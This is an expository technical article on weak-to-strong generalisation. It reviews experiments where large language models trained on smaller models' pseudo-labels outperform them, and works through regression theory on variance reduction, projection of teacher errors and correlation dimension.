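# Variance reduction as an explanation of why a model trained on noisy pseudo-labels can beat its labeller

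## A student that beats the model which labelled its data

Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when a capable model, trained only on the predictions of a less capable one, becomes more accurate than the model it learned from. The less capable model is the teacher and the other is the student. A pseudo-label is a teacher's prediction used as a training label. Engineers have long trained students on teachers' outputs, a practice known as knowledge distillation, but usually to transfer a large model's skill to a small one. In weak-to-strong generalisation, the student is the larger model.

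It is odd that the student does not copy the teacher's mistakes, because training adjusts it to reduce its disagreement with the pseudo-labels, and a wrong pseudo-label counts as much as a right one. A student that met this objective perfectly would reproduce the teacher, mistakes included. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) observed in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that simply fitting unlimited pseudo-labels should produce perfect imitation and therefore no gain. Their remark assumes that the student can represent everything the teacher computes, and much of the later theory depends on whether it can.

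### The experiment of 2023

Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, wanted to simulate a future in which people supervise models more capable than themselves. They took pretrained language models from the GPT-4 family, which spanned seven orders of magnitude in training compute, and used small ones in place of the human supervisors. In their results, "GPT-2-level" means a small model from this family, not GPT-2 itself.

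For each task they fine-tuned a small model, the teacher, on true labels and collected its predictions on held-out examples. They fine-tuned a large model, the student, on those predictions. They also fine-tuned a separate copy of the large model on true labels to find out how well it could have done, and called the result the ceiling. Their measure, the performance gap recovered, is the student's gain over the teacher divided by the ceiling's gain over the teacher. If the teacher gets 60% of answers right, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. A value of 0 means that the student did no better than the teacher, and 1 means that it did as well as the ceiling.

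The results differed greatly between the three families of task. On 22 language datasets, covering topics such as ethics, commonsense inference and sentiment, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level teacher typically recovered about half the gap. Students recovered more than 20% even with very weak teachers, and larger students recovered more. In chess puzzles, where the model had to name the best move, recovery was close to zero with the smallest teachers and could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size. For a given teacher, recovery fell as the student grew. In reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person will prefer, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

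OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement of the work, claimed that a GPT-2-level model could elicit most of GPT-4's capabilities. That is a fair description of the language tasks once the researchers had added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the teacher. With the smallest teacher and largest student, this term raised median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. But a student trained that way no longer just copies its teacher, so the figures from plain fine-tuning are the ones that matter for the puzzle. Burns and colleagues wrote of those results, "It is not obvious why this should happen at all".

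Students did copy some of their teachers' mistakes. They agreed with their teachers on a larger share of test questions than the teachers answered correctly. If a teacher is right 60% of the time and the student agrees with it 75% of the time, for example, they must share an error on at least 15% of the questions. Large students also got worse as training went on, often well before they had finished a single pass through the data. Stopping when true accuracy peaked would have added about 15 percentage points of recovery on the language tasks and about 5 on reward modelling, but this isn't a usable method because it requires true labels. Yet larger students repeated their teachers' errors less often, even though larger models have more capacity to fit them.

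The researchers caution against reading too much into all these numbers. The large models had already been trained on a great deal of human text before the experiment, so a student may have needed only a little further training to give an answer it could already produce.

### Newer measurements on language models

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) propose a filter that discards doubtful pseudo-labels. As a control, they also trained students on unfiltered pseudo-labels. They tested the students on five sets of multiple-choice questions on general and scientific knowledge. Their table includes the student's accuracy before any fine-tuning, which Burns and colleagues' measure leaves out.

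| Accuracy, % | Qwen3-0.6B teaches Qwen3-14B | OLMo2-1B teaches OLMo2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 52.6 | 43.1 |
| Student before fine-tuning | 79.4 | 73.8 |
| Student fine-tuned on pseudo-labels | 86.0 | 74.7 |
| Student fine-tuned on true labels | 87.0 | 81.2 |

The performance gap recovered, by the 2023 definition, is 0.97 for the first pair and 0.83 for the second. Both values are high, but each student was already far ahead of its teacher before training on any pseudo-labels. If one counts only the improvement from fine-tuning, as Uzunoğlu and colleagues do, the Qwen student recovered 87% of the improvement that true labels would have given, and the OLMo student 12%. A high value can therefore reflect pretraining more than what the student learned from its teacher. These teachers were also plain pretrained models that had not been fine-tuned on true labels, unlike the teachers of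 2023 and those in the regression theory below.

Judging chatbot replies remains the hard case. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues paired a Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat teacher with a Qwen3-4B-Base student on a dataset of chat preferences. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, including training on the raw pseudo-labels, and the best recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine AI agents then worked on the problem for five days and found a method that recovered 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) adds that this method recovered 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. Another of the agents' methods, which had recovered 0.78 on the chat preferences, gave no improvement beyond noise when Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model. The agents' methods rely on more than imitation, and several use the student's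 internal representations, or its judgements before training, to correct or discount the teacher's labels. So 0.97 is what a student can reach with help, and an explanation of plain copying only has to account for 0.23, or a little less, on this task.

### The regression problem

Exact formulas for language models are out of reach, so theorists have studied the question in regression, where the task is to predict a number. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that a student can beat its teacher even when both are linear models of the same capacity and follow the same training rule. The effect therefore does not require language, pretraining or a bigger student, but its cause in a linear model may not be its cause in GPT-4.

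The setup here follows *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025). Each input x has a true value f(x), where the function f is unknown. A measured label is y = f(x) + z, where z is random noise with mean zero and variance σ². The teacher fits n measured labels, then predicts a value for each of N fresh inputs. The student fits only these N predictions, called pseudo-labels.

Once trained, the teacher always assigns the same pseudo-label to the same x, so pseudo-labels carry no fresh noise. Any error caused by noise in the n original labels is now part of a fixed function, and the student cannot remove it by relabelling the same x with the teacher.

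*Excess risk* is the squared difference between a model's prediction and f(x), averaged over new inputs and the randomness in training. It is called "excess" because it leaves out the σ² of error that no model can avoid when predicting a fresh noisy label y. Excess risk splits into bias and variance, which is easiest to see at a single input. Suppose f(x) = 10 and the label noise could have come out in three equally likely ways, giving teachers that predict 9, 12 and 15.

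- The squared errors are 1, 4 and 25. Their mean, 10, is the excess risk.
- The average prediction is 12, which misses the truth by 2. The square of that miss, 4, is the *bias*: the part of the excess risk that remains after averaging over the randomness.
- Around their average of 12 the predictions deviate by −3, 0 and 3. The mean of the squares, 6, is the *variance*.

Bias and variance always sum to the excess risk, as 4 and 6 do here. In this example, only the label noise changes between teachers. Other analyses also redraw the training inputs or the features that a model picks at random, so a variance figure means little unless the reader knows what was allowed to vary.

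A *feature* is a number that a model computes from an input. A pretrained network turns each x into a long list of features, φ(x), and the prediction is a weighted sum of them, φ(x)·θ. The network stays fixed, and training chooses only the weights θ. Dong and colleagues argue that this approximately covers ordinary fine-tuning too, because fine-tuning tends to change a pretrained network so little that its output is close to linear in the changes to its parameters. In that case, the features are the derivatives of the output with respect to those parameters.

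*Ridge regression* picks the weights that minimise

(1/n) Σ (φ(xᵢ)·θ − yᵢ)² + α‖θ‖²,

where the sum runs over the training examples, ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and the penalty α > 0 discourages large ones. *Ridgeless regression* has no penalty. It is ordinary least squares, with the rule that when several sets of weights fit equally well, the one with the smallest ‖θ‖² wins. Take one training example with features (1, 2) and label 5. Any weights with θ₁ + 2θ₂ = 5 fit it exactly, (5, 0) for instance, and the ridgeless solution is the smallest of them, (1, 2). Ridge regression with α = 5 gives (0.5, 1) and predicts 2.5 where the label was 5. The penalty has traded accuracy on the training data for smaller weights.

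A network may produce thousands of features that contain far fewer independent pieces of information. If 1,000 features are all mixtures of the same 20 quantities, they span 20 directions, and their *intrinsic dimension* is 20. Formally, this is the rank of the features' covariance matrix, written d_w for the weak teacher and d_s for the strong student. In real networks, the variation along successive directions usually shrinks gradually rather than dropping to zero, so an exact count is an idealisation. Each direction adds a weight to estimate from noisy labels, so a ridgeless teacher's variance grows in proportion to d_w/n. Its bias depends on how closely the best possible weighted sum of its features matches f. The excess risk of that best sum is the approximation error, ρ_w for the teacher and ρ_s for the student. In this setting, "strong" means in part that ρ_s is smaller than ρ_w.

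### What counts as beating the teacher

With risks in place of accuracies, the performance gap recovered becomes

(teacher's risk − student's risk) / (teacher's risk − ceiling's risk),

which is the form that *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) uses for linear regression. The ceiling is the same student with true labels in place of the pseudo-labels.

Suppose the teacher's excess risk is 0.10, the student's is 0.06 and the ceiling's is 0.01. The student beats its teacher and recovers 0.04/0.09, or 44%, of the gap between teacher and ceiling. Now suppose that training the student directly on the teacher's n true labels gives an excess risk of 0.05. The student trained on pseudo-labels still shows weak-to-strong generalisation, which requires only that it beat its teacher, but training without the teacher would have given a better result. Dong and colleagues measure this comparison separately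 as the outperforming ratio, which is the relevant measure for deciding how to use a small stock of true labels.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves that beating the teacher does not imply matching the ceiling, which is the same student trained on clean labels, nor the reverse. A student can match the ceiling and still lose to its teacher if its features are poor. For example, its risk might be 0.20 whether it trains on true labels or pseudo-labels, while the teacher's risk is 0.10. The performance gap recovered is no guide in such a case, because the teacher already does better than the ceiling and there is no gap to recover.

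There are three competing explanations for why the student beats its teacher. The first, variance reduction, is that part of the teacher's error comes from the particular n noisy labels it was trained on, and a student that fits many pseudo-labels averages some of that error out. The second is that the student copies only the errors its own features can express and drops the rest, whether or not they came from noise. The third is that regularisation, through a weight penalty or early stopping, keeps the student from fitting the teacher closely enough to copy all its mistakes.

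## What averaging removes from a teacher's errors

The mean of many noisy measurements is usually more accurate than a single measurement. Whether averaging can explain weak-to-strong generalisation in the same way depends on what varies from one pseudo-label to the next, because all N labels come from one trained teacher, whose mistakes are fixed.

### Fresh noise on every label

In the simplest case, someone measures the label of each of N inputs, and each measurement has an independent error with mean zero and variance v. Suppose the true function is a weighted sum of d features, so a linear model can represent it exactly. How much of the noise ends up in a least-squares fit?

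Treat the N labels as the coordinates of one point in N-dimensional space. Any choice of weights gives N predictions, which also form a point, and since there are d weights, all such points together make up a flat d-dimensional subspace. Least squares picks the point of this subspace nearest to the labels, which amounts to dropping a perpendicular onto it. The true values already lie in the subspace, so the perpendicular leaves them where they are, and the error of the fit is the projection of the noise alone. Independent noise of equal variance has no preferred direction. Its expected squared length is v along each of N perpendicular directions, and the projection keeps d of them. The squared errors on the N inputs therefore sum to v d on average, which makes the excess risk per input

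v d/N.

With one constant feature, the formula gives v/N, the variance of a mean. *Random design analysis of ridge regression* (Hsu, Kakade and Zhang, 2011) points out that the formula is exact if the noise variance is the same at every input. If v is only the largest variance, the formula gives an upper bound.

On new inputs the error is larger. The fitted weights miss the true ones by (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀz, where Φ is the table of features, with one row per training input, and z is the list of noise values. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the features, the expected squared error at a fresh input is v times the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of Σ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹. For Gaussian features the average of (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ is known exactly: it is Σ⁻¹/(N − d − 1). The product is then the d-dimensional identity matrix divided by N − d − 1, and the excess risk is

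v d/(N − d − 1),

provided that N is greater than d + 1. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*, give this proof.

The difference between the two formulas matters only when data are scarce. With 20 features and 1,000 labels, the risk is 0.020v on both the training inputs and fresh ones. With 25 labels, it is 0.8v on the training inputs and 5v on fresh ones. In a small sample, the inputs may barely vary along some direction, leaving little information for estimating that direction's weight. Sudjianto and Burakov found in simulations that the Gaussian formula understates the risk for small samples when the features have heavy tails (extreme values are common).

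A language model teacher that samples its answers at random also adds new noise to each one. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* describes a 2026 experiment on house prices in which students trained on the average of several teacher responses varied less from one another than students trained on single responses. Averaging just two responses per input greatly reduced this variation, both in linear regression and in neural networks. Students that vary less are not necessarily closer to the truth, because averaging reduces the randomness of sampling but leaves whatever the teacher gets wrong on average.

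### Labels that are right 70% of the time

The same reasoning seems even stronger with yes-or-no labels. If each label is independently right with probability 0.7, a majority of 3 labels for the same question is right 78% of the time, a majority of 11 about 92%, and a majority of 101 more than 99.9%.

In *LLMAAA*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) use this argument to explain why their students beat their teachers. They assume that the teacher gives the right label with some probability p above one half, and that the student can represent any function. The student that minimises the training loss then assigns probability p to the right answer on every input, and because p is above one half, it always chooses that answer.

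They acknowledge that a real teacher without random sampling always gives the same label to the same input, but argue that the conclusion still holds because the teacher's predictions are random across inputs. This step fails because, as Burns and colleagues pointed out, a student that can represent everything its teacher computes will imitate the teacher perfectly when given unlimited pseudo-labels. Its accuracy is then p, the same as the teacher's.

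Suppose a teacher reads chest X-rays and mislabels every image from one hospital, which supplies 30% of the images of ill patients and 30% of the images of healthy ones. An image drawn at random gets the right label with probability 0.7, and successive draws are independent, so the labels pass the test that Zhang and colleagues set. But every label from that hospital is wrong, so a majority vote over 11 of them is wrong too. A student whose features register both the disease and the hospital's stamp on the image will learn to reverse the diagnosis whenever the stamp appears, and a million more pseudo-labels will only make it do so more reliably.

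A student whose features capture the disease but not the stamp cannot treat that hospital's images differently. Of the images showing disease, 70% are labelled "ill", so the student learns to call all of them ill and is right about the images from the hospital where its teacher is always wrong. Both students have the same teacher and labels, but they differ in whether their features can distinguish the images the teacher mislabels.

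Zhang and colleagues' experiments also give the majority argument little support. ChatGPT labelled 500 examples, and BERT, a much smaller model, trained on the labels to find names in text or to identify how two people are related. On a 100-point scale that counts both missed items and false alarms, ChatGPT averaged 75.28 over three datasets. The BERT students averaged 79.21 when the researchers repeatedly chose the examples on which the current student was least confident, and 75.26 when they chose examples at random. If the teacher's mistakes had been random and independent, randomly chosen examples should also have produced a gain, although 500 may be too few to show it. The researchers also used 100 human-labelled examples to prompt the teacher and to weight the student's training data, so the gain of about four points may have other causes.

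### One fixed teacher and many inputs

In regression, we can identify exactly which of the teacher's errors a student drops. Let the teacher's prediction be f(x) + e(x), where the error e is a fixed function of x. The only randomness is then in which N inputs the student receives.

In the notation of Li and Cai, Pe is the weighted sum of the student's features that is closest to the teacher's error e in mean squared difference over inputs, and Qe is the remainder, so e = Pe + Qe. The student can represent Pe but not Qe. None of the student's features is correlated with Qe, because if one were, adding a small multiple of it to Pe would give a weighted sum closer to e. Pe and Qe are therefore uncorrelated too, and their squared sizes add as in Pythagoras' theorem: ‖e‖² = ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qe‖², where ‖e‖² is the mean of e(x)² over inputs.

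Assume for now that the student could represent the true function perfectly, with weights θ*. Training by least squares then works out as follows.

1. Pe is also a weighted sum of the student's features, with some weights δ. The pseudo-label at xᵢ is therefore φ(xᵢ)·(θ* + δ) + Qe(xᵢ).
2. The student fits the first term exactly. Its weights come out as θ* + δ, plus a disturbance that results from trying to fit Qe.
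3. The weights δ do not depend on N. However many pseudo-labels the student trains on, it copies Pe whole.
4. The disturbance is (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ Σ φ(xᵢ)Qe(xᵢ), where the sum runs over the N inputs. Each term of the sum has mean zero, because Qe is uncorrelated with the features, and the terms are independent, because the inputs are. Their average shrinks towards zero as N grows, and its expected square shrinks as 1/N.
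5. Over the student's d_s directions, the disturbance adds about ‖Qe‖² d_s/N to the risk. That is the v d/N of ordinary label noise, with ‖Qe‖² in place of v.

The teacher's excess risk is ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qe‖², and for large N the student's is approximately

‖Pe‖² + (d_s/N)‖Qe‖².

For example, suppose each input consists of two independent coin flips, u and v, each equal to +1 or −1. (Here v is a feature, not a variance.) The truth is 2u, and the teacher predicts 2.3u + 0.4v. Its error is 0.3u + 0.4v, so its risk is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. The student is given only u. When u = +1, the pseudo-label is 2.7 or 1.9, depending on v. The student can't distinguish the two cases, so it predicts close to their average, 2.3. Its risk is exactly 0.09 + 0.16/N after N pseudo-labels, or 0.0916 after 100. A student given both features fits the teacher perfectly, so its risk stays at 0.25 however many pseudo-labels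 it trains on.

The averaging works because v takes both values among inputs with identical student features. Labelling the same input repeatedly would not help, since the pair u = +1, v = −1 receives the pseudo-label 1.9 every time. The averaging therefore requires the teacher's error to be independent of the student's features across inputs, but does not require the errors to be independent from one label to the next.

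A student that lacks the teacher's feature can still inherit the teacher's error if its own feature is correlated with the missing one. Suppose that u and v agree on 90% of inputs instead of half, which makes their correlation 0.8. The teacher's risk is then 0.442. The student still has only u, but u now predicts most of v, so Pe becomes 0.62u and a risk of about 0.384 remains however large N is. The student removes 13% of the teacher's excess risk, compared with 64% when u and v were independent.

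### How far the d_s/N rate holds

For Gaussian features, Sudjianto and Burakov show that the disturbance adds exactly ‖Qe‖² d_s/(N − d_s − 1), because uncorrelated Gaussian variables are also independent, so Qe behaves exactly like label noise. They also show that when the student cannot fully represent the truth, its approximation error ρ_s enters the risk directly, and the part of the truth it misses disturbs the fit along with Qe.

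Outside the Gaussian case, uncorrelated variables need not be independent, so Qe may be largest on the inputs that most influence the fit. Hsu and colleagues cover this more general case in their study of linear regression when the true function is not linear, where the gap between the truth and the best linear fit plays the role of Qe. Although this gap is a deterministic function of x, its effect on the risk still falls in proportion to 1/N. The d_s/N rate holds up to a constant factor, as long as no input has features too extreme relative to the rest of the sample.

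They also show that the gap has no effect if the inputs are treated as fixed and risk is measured only on them. The best linear fit to the sample is then the target itself, and there is no wider population from which it could differ. The disturbance from Qe therefore comes only from which inputs happened to enter the sample, and a larger sample remedies it.

Increasing the sample size does not reduce Pe, whereas it does reduce the error from measured labels, which are noisy but right on average. In an example with 20 Gaussian features, measured labels have noise variance 1, and the teacher's pseudo-labels are a smooth function with ‖Pe‖² = 0.05 and no Qe. By Sudjianto and Burakov's formulas, a student trained on 100 pseudo-labels has a risk of 0.05, compared with 0.25 for one trained on 100 measured labels. The risks are equal at 421 labels. At 1,000, measured labels give 0.02, while pseudo-labels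 still give 0.05.

Sudjianto and Burakov looked for this floor in 231,521 credit card complaints, where the task was to predict whether the customer would receive money. A student trained on the probabilities from a logistic-regression teacher had the same cost of wrong decisions as the teacher, while a student trained on the actual outcomes had a cost 8% lower. We would expect this if the first student could represent nearly all of its teacher's error, but the comparison doesn't establish that it could.

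### Where the noise in the teacher's training goes

The split between Pe and Qe does not depend on how the error arose. Li and Cai do not assume that a teacher's errors average to zero or that they are independent of anything. In the coin-flip example, the teacher's unwanted 0.4v could come from bad luck in its n training labels or from a flaw that every teacher of its kind would share. A student with only u drops it in both cases and gains about ‖Qe‖². The rival explanation, based on what the student cannot represent, starts from this result.

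If the extra 0.3u came from noise in the labels the teacher was trained on, it counts as variance, but the student still keeps it. To average that noise away, the student would need other teachers trained on other labels, and it has only one teacher. A student can therefore average out the teacher's training noise only where that noise falls outside the student's own features.

The variance account also depends on which features the noise affects. Dong and colleagues use the example of identifying a car's make from a photograph. A strong student may rely on the logo, which takes few features to represent, and a weak teacher on the car's shape, which takes many. Noise in the teacher's training labels distorts the weights it gives to shape features. If shape and logo features are nearly uncorrelated across photographs, those distortions act like independent label noise for a student that relies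 on logos, and their effect shrinks in proportion to d_s/N. In their exact formula for the variance, this reduction depends on how much the two sets of features overlap.

### Several teachers

With several teachers, one can average over training noise directly. Suppose that m teachers each have an error with mean zero and variance v, and that the errors of any two have correlation c. The variance now covers both the random input and the randomness in each teacher's training. The variance of the average error is the sum of all variances and covariances divided by m². There are m variances of size v and m(m − 1) covariances of size cv, so the total is

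(mv + m(m − 1)cv)/m² = v(c + (1 − c)/m).

Only the second term shrinks as m grows. The first, vc, is a floor that no number of teachers can lower.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides a realistic value of c. Nine language models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, and a judgment counted as an error if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. The table shows the share of v that remains at that correlation and, for comparison, when errors are independent.

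| Teachers averaged | Independent errors | Correlation 0.391 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.696 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.513 |
| 9 | 0.111 | 0.459 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.397 |

Nine correlated teachers reduce the variance about as much as 2.2 independent ones would, and even an unlimited number would reduce it less than 2.6 independent ones. Correlation also limited accuracy. The majority vote of Kohli's nine models was right on 72.0% of questions and the best single model on 71.8%, while independent errors would have given the majority about 94%. *Multi-Teacher Ensemble Distillation* (2026) names shared training data and similar architectures as two likely sources of such correlation.

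However, the correlation between the teachers' errors can be misleading for a student trained on the teachers' average, because the student drops most of Qe anyway. For example, the earlier student that has only the feature u could be trained on the average of its first teacher and a second teacher of equal accuracy.

- If the partner's error is −0.3u + 0.4v, the two errors have a correlation of +0.28. Their average is 0.4v, with a risk of 0.16. The student drops nearly all of it, and its own risk falls to 0.16/N.
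- If the partner's error is 0.3u − 0.4v, the correlation is −0.28. The average error is 0.3u, with a risk of only 0.09, but the student copies it whole and keeps the 0.09.

Anyone choosing a partner by the accuracy of the averaged labels would pick the second, but once N is large, the student does no better with that pair than with the first teacher alone. Li and Cai prove that this can happen in general, since the same correlations between teachers' raw errors are compatible with a range of risks for the student. In one set of simulated teachers with structured errors, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.34, compared with 0.70 when the errors had no preferred direction. Li and Cai leave open whether real teachers behave like the simulated ones.

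## The variance account in ridgeless regression

A student with a single teacher keeps the part of the teacher's training noise that its own features can express and averages out most of the rest. Dong and colleagues measure both parts exactly for ridgeless regression. Their result is the strongest case for variance reduction because it shows that the student can beat its teacher even when both models can represent the truth almost perfectly.

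In most earlier theories, the student had better features than its teacher. In their slides for ICML 2025, a machine learning conference, Dong and colleagues describe two ways a student can be stronger. It may have new knowledge, which lowers its approximation error. Or it may use existing knowledge more efficiently, which lowers its error in estimating weights from limited data, and their theorem is about this second case.

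### What the theorem assumes

This section uses the regression problem described earlier, without a penalty at either stage. The intrinsic dimensions d_w and d_s are both far below the number of features. Each model has enough training inputs to determine a weight for every direction, and n is greater than d_w + 1.

Both models are adequate for the task. Their approximation errors ρ_w and ρ_s together are far smaller than the label noise variance σ².

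The exact formula requires Gaussian features with mean zero. For sub-gaussian features, whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, Dong and colleagues give an upper bound of the same form, up to a constant factor. The bound also requires that no combination of features be too likely to fall very close to zero. Otherwise the teacher's training inputs might hardly vary along some direction, and the teacher's weight for that direction could be very inaccurate.

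The last assumption is that both models build their features from the same list of uncorrelated quantities, each with mean zero and variance 1. One model might mix the first 200 of them and the other the last 100. A unit-length direction u in the teacher's space and a unit-length direction v in the student's each define a feature. Because the models share the list, the cosine of the angle between u and v is the correlation between the two features across inputs. For two arbitrary networks with separate coordinates, an angle between their feature vectors would be meaningless.

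In this section, *variance* means the excess risk that comes from noise in the teacher's n labels, averaged over both draws of inputs. All other excess risk counts as bias, including error that depends on which inputs a model was trained on.

### Correlation dimension

To measure how much the two sets of features overlap, Dong and colleagues use canonical angles. Among all weighted sums of the student's features and all weighted sums of the teacher's, take the pair with the highest correlation. The angle whose cosine equals that correlation is the first canonical angle. Then look for the next best pair among weighted sums uncorrelated with those already chosen, and continue until the smaller space has no directions left. The *correlation dimension* is the sum of the squared cosines:

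d_sw = cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + …

d_sw lies between 0 and the smaller of d_w and d_s. A squared correlation is the share of one feature's variance that another can predict linearly, so d_sw is the effective number of the teacher's feature directions that the student could predict linearly from its own features.

Suppose that d_w = 200 and d_s = 100, so there are 100 canonical angles. If the models share 10 directions and are otherwise uncorrelated, ten angles are 0°, ninety are 90°, and d_sw is 10. It is also 10 if the models share no direction but forty pairs of directions have a correlation of 0.5 and the rest are uncorrelated, because each of the forty contributes 0.5² = 0.25. The paper's introduction writes the sum without the squares, which would give 20 in the second case, but the formal definition and the proof use the squares.

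### The formula

Under these assumptions the teacher's variance is

σ² d_w/(n − d_w − 1),

and the student's is

σ² [d_sw + (d_s/N)(d_w − d_sw)]/(n − d_w − 1).

The teacher's noise is spread equally over d_w directions. The student copies the noise in the d_sw overlapping directions, and this copied noise is the part of the error called Pe earlier. The student multiplies the noise in the other d_w − d_sw directions by d_s/N, which is small when there are many pseudo-labels.

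If the student's features include all of the teacher's, then d_sw = d_w, and the student imitates the teacher perfectly and has the same variance. If d_sw is below d_w and N is above d_s, the student's variance is lower. A student with fewer directions than its teacher always meets the first condition, because d_sw cannot exceed d_s. Dong and colleagues expect such students to be common, citing a 2021 finding by Aghajanyan and colleagues that better pretrained language models tend to have lower intrinsic dimensions.

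However, the formula does not require the student to be the stronger model. If n = 1,001, N = 10,000, σ² = 1, the correlation dimension is 10, and the teacher has 100 directions and the student 200, then the teacher's variance is 0.111 and the student's is 0.013. In this account, an inefficient model also gains from learning from an efficient one, as long as their features differ enough.

### Why the formula holds

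The proof follows the noise in the teacher's labels through two least-squares fits.

1. Least squares is linear in the labels. The teacher's weights are therefore the sum of two sets: those it would have learned from noise-free labels, and those it would have learned from the noise alone. The student's fit is linear too, so its predictions split in the same way. The variance comes entirely from the second set.
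2. Rewrite the teacher's features as d_w uncorrelated combinations g₁, g₂ and so on, each with variance 1. Without a penalty, this leaves the predictions unchanged. Noise in the labels gives the weight of each g an error with mean zero. For Gaussian features, the average of the inverse covariance used in the previous section shows that each of these errors has variance σ²/(n − d_w − 1) and that they are uncorrelated with one another. Adding up d_w of them gives the teacher's variance.
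3. The errors are equally large in all directions, so any choice of uncorrelated combinations will do. Choose those that match the canonical angles. Each g is then cos θ · h + sin θ · r, where h is a weighted sum of the student's features, r is uncorrelated with all of them, and both have variance 1.
4. The student projects the teacher's predictions on the N inputs onto the predictions it can make itself. It can make h exactly, so h survives the projection whole. Because the features are Gaussian, r is independent of the student's features and behaves like fresh label noise, of which the projection keeps a share d_s/N. Products of h and r average to zero.
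5. Each g therefore passes on cos²θ + (d_s/N) sin²θ of its noise. Over all d_w of them, the squared cosines add up to d_sw and the squared sines to d_w − d_sw.

Dong and colleagues divide the sum slightly differently in their appendix, and one of their steps is valid only if every canonical angle is 0° or 90°. Splitting each g as in step 3 gives the same formula without that restriction.

Step 4 is also the weak point of the extension to sub-gaussian features. The appendix uses the same argument to obtain the factor d_s/N for these features, although r need not be independent of the student's features in this case. The results of Hsu and colleagues suggest that the factor still holds up to a constant if no input is too extreme.

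### Risk on which inputs?

The formula slightly favours the student by evaluating it on the N inputs it was trained on. A projection cannot lengthen a vector, so on those inputs the student's variance can never exceed the teacher's, whatever the features.

On fresh inputs with Gaussian features, d_s/(N − d_s − 1) replaces d_s/N. This factor is below 1, which gives the student a lower variance than the teacher, only if N > 2d_s + 1. With d_w = 200, d_s = 100, d_sw = 10, n = 1,001, σ² = 1 and only N = 150 pseudo-labels, the teacher's variance is 0.25. The student's variance is 0.171 on its own training inputs but 0.497 on fresh ones, so it is lower than the teacher's only on the training inputs. With 10,000 pseudo-labels, the student's two variances agree to four decimal places.

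The teacher's variance also depends on the inputs used to measure it. On its own n training inputs, the variance is σ² d_w/n, or 0.20 here, and some statements in the paper use that figure. The comparisons below use 0.25, the teacher's variance on the inputs it labels for the student.

### A worked example

With σ² = 1, n = 1,001, d_w = 200 and d_s = 100 held fixed, we can compare a student whose correlation dimension with its teacher is 10 to one whose correlation dimension is 90.

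| Variance | d_sw = 10 | d_sw = 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| Student, 1,000 pseudo-labels | 0.0363 | 0.1263 |
| Student, 10,000 pseudo-labels | 0.0149 | 0.1139 |
| Student, unlimited pseudo-labels | 0.0125 | 0.1125 |
| Same student, trained directly on the n labels | 0.1111 | 0.1111 |

Both students beat their teacher. With 10,000 pseudo-labels, the first has 6% of the teacher's variance and the second 46%, and these ratios would be the same for any n and σ². A ceiling model with the student's features, trained on measured labels for all 11,001 inputs, has a variance of about 0.009. If approximation errors are negligible, the first student recovers 98% of the performance gap and the second 57%.

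More pseudo-labels cannot reduce a student's variance below σ² d_sw/(n − d_w − 1). The two terms in the bracket are equal when N = (d_w/d_sw − 1)d_s, and beyond that point adding pseudo-labels can at most halve the variance. The first student reaches that point at 1,900 pseudo-labels and the second at 122. For the second student, only changing the teacher or giving its current teacher more measured labels can now reduce the variance much further.

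The second student would have done slightly better without a teacher. Its variance is 0.1111 when it is trained directly on the 1,001 measured labels, compared with 0.1125 when it is trained on unlimited pseudo-labels. With 10,000 pseudo-labels, training on the teacher's labels is better only when d_sw is below about 88. Yet this student recovers 57% of the gap, which would look like a success in an experiment that did not include direct training.

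This comparison also depends on the number of measured labels, n. If n is barely above d_w + 1, the teacher's weights are very unreliable. With 211 labels, the first student's variance is 1.19, which is well below its teacher's 20 but above the 0.91 of direct training. Direct training does better with so few labels because it estimates only 100 weights.

### The student's bias

The theorem gives an exact value for the student's variance but only an upper bound on its bias:

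student's bias ≤ teacher's bias + ρ_s.

This comes from the same projection. The student inherits only the part of the teacher's systematic error that it can represent, which is at most all of it, and the part of the truth that the student cannot represent adds at most ρ_s. For Gaussian features, the teacher's bias is ρ_w[1 + d_w/(n − d_w − 1)]. The extra term appears because the part of the truth outside the teacher's features disturbs its fit as label noise would.

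The bound on the student's bias is therefore never below the teacher's bias. Dong and colleagues note that a student with ρ_s = 0 and fewer directions than its teacher has a strictly lower bias than the teacher. They do not calculate the difference, which would require further assumptions about the true function. If ρ_s is above zero, the student's bias can be higher than the teacher's, even when the student's features suit the task better.

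Let a, b and c be independent Gaussian features with variance 1, and let the true function be a + 0.3b + 0.2c. The teacher can use only a and c, so its approximation error is 0.3² = 0.09. The student can use only a and b, so its approximation error is 0.2² = 0.04, which makes it the stronger model by the paper's definition. With unlimited data at both stages, the teacher predicts a + 0.2c. The student predicts a, because it cannot use c and the pseudo-labels do not depend on b. It misses both the b and c terms, so its excess risk is 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13, compared with the teacher's 0.09.

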